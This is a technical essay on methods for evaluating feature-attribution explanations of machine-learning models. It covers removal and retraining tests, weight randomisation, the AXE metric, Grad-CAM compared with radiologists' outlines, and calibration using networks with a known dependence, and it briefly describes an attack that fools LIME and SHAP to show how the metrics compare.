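Full retraining hides the difference whether the evaluator removes or keeps the highlighted patch. Freezing the hidden layers reveals it here, but hidden layers in real models often carry information that the final layer ignores. If the hidden layers in this example also encoded the right patch, both values in the last row would be 100%.

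Cai and colleagues combined two accuracy curves, one for keeping the highest-scoring features and one for removing those with the largest absolute scores. They retrained only the last layer in both cases. The table shows the area between the curves, and a larger area is better.

| Network and data | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, MNIST digits | 26.0 | 39.5 | 72.5 |
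| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | −1.4 | 5.2 | 20.0 |
| EfficientNet, STL10 | −0.4 | 0.9 | 21.7 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 2.8 | 9.6 | 21.5 |
| Swin transformer, ImageNet | −5.0 | 14.4 | 3.3 |

Cai and colleagues cite the strong results for Integrated Gradients as support for the new tests, because theory led them to expect it to score best. That reasoning is partly circular. The tests also replace removed pixels with the same baseline that Integrated Gradients uses, so both represent a missing pixel the same way. The Swin result shows that sharing a baseline doesn't guarantee a good score. Cai and colleagues suggest that contributions may have cancelled out on Swin, as they do for $f = (x_1 - x_2)^2$ at the point $(1,1)$. The function is zero all along the straight path from $(0,0)$, so Integrated Gradients assigns both features zero, although changing either one alone would change the output.

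### Randomising the weights

One can also damage the model instead of the input. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replace a network's trained weights with random ones, all at once, in successive layers, or in a single layer, and compare the explanations before and after. The weights hold everything the network has learned, so an explanation that stays the same when all of them are replaced cannot depend on that learning. A companion test compares the network with one trained on shuffled labels. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), guided backpropagation and a method that combines it with Grad-CAM were among those insensitive to the weights.

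Classifier error cannot explain a failure on the weight test, because the test uses neither labels nor intended features. We learn much less from a pass, because an incorrect explainer can also pass. For the model $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, an explainer that reports $(w_2, w_1)$ would respond to every change in the weights but give each feature the other's score.

Whether a method fails the weight test also depends on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on images that contain two objects, only one of which determines the label. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation now passed. Their maps highlighted the relevant object for trained networks and looked different for random ones. In an image with a single object, any method that responds to edges will outline that object, even for an untrained network, so similar maps may reflect the image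 more than the explainer.

### Predicting the model's output from the highlighted features

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, propose a test for tabular data that involves neither retraining nor altered inputs. They start from three principles:

- Local contextualisation: an evaluation should not always favour the same explanation for different inputs.
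- Model relativism: it should not always favour the same explanation for different models.
- On-manifold evaluation: it should not depend on how the model treats inputs that are unlike the real data.

Their method, AXE, measures how well the highlighted features predict the model's output. For each row of the table, it takes the $n$ features with the largest absolute scores and finds the $k$ rows most similar to it in these features. It then uses the model's outputs for these neighbours to predict the model's output for the original row. The AXE score is the share of rows for which this prediction is right. To avoid choosing one $n$, an evaluator can repeat the calculation for every $n$ and use the area under the resulting curve.

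In one example, the data form four clusters, centred on $(2,2)$, $(-2,2)$, $(-2,-2)$ and $(2,-2)$, and the model predicts 1 whenever $x_1 > 0$. For a row at $(2,2)$, if the explanation names $x_1$, the neighbours come from the two clusters on the right, where the model always predicts 1, so AXE is close to 1. If it names $x_2$, the neighbours come from the two upper clusters, where the predictions are mixed, so AXE is about 0.5. In a test that perturbs $x_1$, the prediction doesn't change until the perturbation is large enough to cross zero, and a perturbation that large often puts the row in the empty space between clusters.

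Rawal and colleagues object to comparing explanations with an ideal one. For a linear model with weights $(0.7, 0.3)$, six common metrics give a perfect score to any explanation with two positive values, the first larger than the second. The scores would be the same if the weights were $(0.99, 0.01)$ or $(0.99, 0.98)$. The January 2026 follow-up, *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, applies this objection to equally accurate models. Judging explanations against one ideal per input rewards explainers for giving the same explanation for every model, which hides the differences that explanations should reveal.

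The example with weights mostly counts against metrics that keep only ranks and signs, since the L1 distance would distinguish $(0.99, 0.01)$ from $(0.99, 0.98)$. The argument about a fixed ideal applies to any metric, because the problem is using $G$ where the evaluator needs $M$.

Their main experiment uses an attack on LIME and SHAP. Both explainers query the model on artificial inputs, so an attacker can build a model that discriminates by race or sex on real data but responds to a harmless "foil" feature on inputs that look artificial. The explainer then highlights the foil. Rawal and colleagues took ten such models for credit and criminal justice data, wrote correct and misleading explanations by hand, and scored them. AXE scores ranged from 0.955 to 1.000 for the correct explanations and from 0.680 to 0.765 for those that named a foil. Two metrics that perturb features failed to score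 the correct explanation higher in 10 of 20 comparisons, three for one metric and seven for the other.

AXE also has a limitation, because it scores an explanation using only the real data, the highlighted features and the model's predictions. Two models with the same predictions therefore get the same score for any given explanation. The classifier that reads the left patch and the one that reads the right patch make identical predictions, so either patch gets a full AXE score for both classifiers. Model relativism matters most in this case. The 2026 paper's description of AXE as distinguishing models that make different predictions is consistent with this limitation, but the paper also claims that AXE can determine when a model uses protected attributes. The foils scored well below 1, so none was a good substitute for the protected feature. A postcode that matched race in every record would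 have scored as high as race.

In the 2025 paper, Rawal and colleagues also compared AXE with other metrics on seven explainers, including a random one. The two perturbation metrics often ranked the random explainer rather well, a simple warning sign that any evaluator can check for.

### Comparing heat maps with radiologists' outlines

In medicine, evaluators often use an expert's outline as the ground truth. In *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023) show how much the evaluation's result depends on the model. They trained a DenseNet network to recognise lung and heart conditions in X-rays, then trained it further on images with radiologists' outlines. They rewarded one version for Grad-CAM maps inside the outline and another for maps outside it. The hit rate is how often the map's highest point lies inside the outline.

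| Condition | Version of the network | Model AUC | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | original | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Atelectasis | rewarded for inside | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Atelectasis | rewarded for outside | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | original | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | rewarded for inside | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | rewarded for outside | 0.87 | 0.00 |

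Every row uses the same explainer and architecture, yet for the second condition two networks with the same AUC have hit rates of 0.93 and 0. Someone who evaluated only one of these networks would reach a firm and possibly wrong conclusion about Grad-CAM. In 2022, Saporta and colleagues concluded from a similar comparison that heat maps localise too poorly for medical use. Baniecki and colleagues reply that such benchmarks mainly measure the combination of model and explainer.

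The experiment does not show whether the extra training changed which parts of the X-ray the network uses or only the internal quantities from which Grad-CAM computes its map. Both are possible because the training rewarded particular maps. Removing the outlined region and rerunning the networks could help to decide between them.

### When two tests favour opposite classes

If perturbation tests are a good substitute for ground truth, they should agree with it where both are available. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025) tests this on artificial time series of 150 steps. Each series contains a pattern, such as a wave or a pulse, at a random place in background noise. In class 1 the pattern is either twice as strong or twice as long as in class 0. Four patterns and these two contrasts give eight datasets.

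They trained two architectures on each dataset and explained the predictions with the gradient, Integrated Gradients and occlusion. Test accuracy was between 90% and 100%, except for one network at 72%. The ground-truth score is the area under the precision-recall curve, adjusted so that random explanations get about 0. The perturbation score compares the network's confidence after removing the lowest-scoring steps with its confidence after removing the highest-scoring ones.

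Averaged over networks and explainers, ground-truth scores were higher for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets, while perturbation scores were higher for class 0 in six. For the wave that differed in strength, occlusion on one architecture had ground-truth scores of 0.31 for class 0 and 0.68 for class 1. When Baer and colleagues replaced the removed steps with zeros, the perturbation scores were 0.56 for class 0 and 0.23 for class 1. Within individual datasets and classes, rank correlations between the two measures ranged from −0.18 to 0.29.

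Baer and colleagues warn that perturbation scores may not show whether an explanation finds the distinguishing pattern. But that pattern is $G$, and a network may need only part of it. They acknowledge elsewhere that a network may detect only the start of a level shift, in which case a faithful explanation would cover little of the pattern. They also again infer from the networks' accuracy that classifier bias did not cause the differences between classes. The perturbation scores have their own weaknesses, since removing time steps creates series unlike those the network was trained on. Where the patterns differed in length, Baer and colleagues also removed 30 steps from one class and 60 from the other.

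The disagreement shows that an average over both classes can hide opposite results, so evaluators should report each class separately. It does not identify which test is faulty.

### Rehearsing on networks with a known dependence

Engineers can use Zhou and colleagues' label flipping to calibrate an explainer before trusting it on a real model. Suppose a hospital worries that its cancer detector relies on a timestamp in the X-rays. Its engineers can use their own X-rays, architecture and training procedure to train one group of networks that must use a planted timestamp. They train a second group on images with random timestamps and intact labels, then add and remove timestamps to confirm that these networks ignore them. They fix the explainer's settings and a threshold for counting the timestamp as highlighted, then count how often the explainer highlights it in each group.

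Suppose, using invented numbers, that the explainer raises the alarm for 18 of 20 networks that use the timestamp and for 3 of 20 that ignore it. An alarm is then $0.90/0.15 = 6$ times as likely if the network uses the timestamp. If the engineers had put the probability that the real detector uses the timestamp at 20%, an alarm raises the odds from 0.25 to 1.5, a probability of 60%. Without an alarm, the odds fall to $0.25 \times 0.10/0.85 \approx 0.03$, a probability of about 3%. These rates are uncertain because each group has only 20 networks. The 95% interval for the detection rate runs from about 68% to 99%.

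The rehearsal measures the explainer's errors on networks that rely on known features, but the engineers have to assume that the real detector is similar. A planted timestamp may be clearer than a natural artifact, and a real network may combine the timestamp with the tumour. If the engineers can cleanly erase the timestamp from real images, they can test more directly whether the detector relies on it. The rehearsal is more useful for features that are hard to edit, but it provides no evidence about an artifact that nobody thought to plant.

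### Crossing several models with several explainers

A second design applies every explainer to every one of several retrained models and compares the variation from each source. Let $y_{ij}$ be the average score of explainer $j$ on model $i$, for example the attribution share inside the radiologists' outlines. It splits into

$$y_{ij} = \mu + m_i + e_j + r_{ij}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall mean, $m_i$ is the model's effect, $e_j$ the explainer's effect, and $r_{ij}$ what is particular to the pair. The numbers in this table are invented for illustration.

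| | Explainer A | Explainer B | Explainer C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Model 2 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Model 3 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The model effects are 0.15, −0.15 and 0, and the explainer effects are 0.05, 0 and −0.05. Squaring each effect and summing over the nine cells gives 0.135 for the models, 0.015 for the explainers and 0.0004 for the pairs. The models therefore account for about 90% of the variation. An evaluator who tested only one model could not have known this from a single row.

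The evaluator cannot tell from these scores whether the explainers are nearly right, because the scores do not reveal an error that all the explainers share. Suppose the true shares for the three models are 0.90, 0.60 and 0.75, and every explainer understates them by 0.20 on average. The table would be the same if the true shares were 0.70, 0.40 and 0.55 and the explainers had no common bias. If $t_i$ is the true share for model $i$ and $b$ is the error common to all explainers, the scores depend on them only through the sum $t_i + b$, so raising every $t_i$ by 0.20 and lowering $b$ by 0.20 leaves the scores unchanged. Comparing rows also cannot reveal an error that all the models share, such as all three reading the timestamp.

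Differences between rows can also arise without classifier error. Networks for DNA sequences can behave identically on every real sequence but have different gradients because they started from different weights. If all the explainers in the table used gradients, this noise would look like an effect of the model. Including explainers that work differently, such as occlusion, makes a shared bias less likely.

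Baniecki and colleagues came close to this design. They combined three architectures with four explainers, trained each pair towards and away from the outlines, and fitted a regression to the gap in the share of top-ranked pixels inside the outline. Changing the architecture moved the gap by up to 0.072, and changing the explainer by up to 0.082. They trained each model with a single random seed, so the effect of an architecture may partly be due to chance. Training each architecture several times would show how much of the effect is chance.

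The evaluator can also add rows for rehearsal networks whose dependence is known from interventions. If the true share for these networks is 0.90 and the explainers average 0.70, the common error is −0.20. Correcting the other rows by this amount assumes that the explainers make the same error on the real networks.
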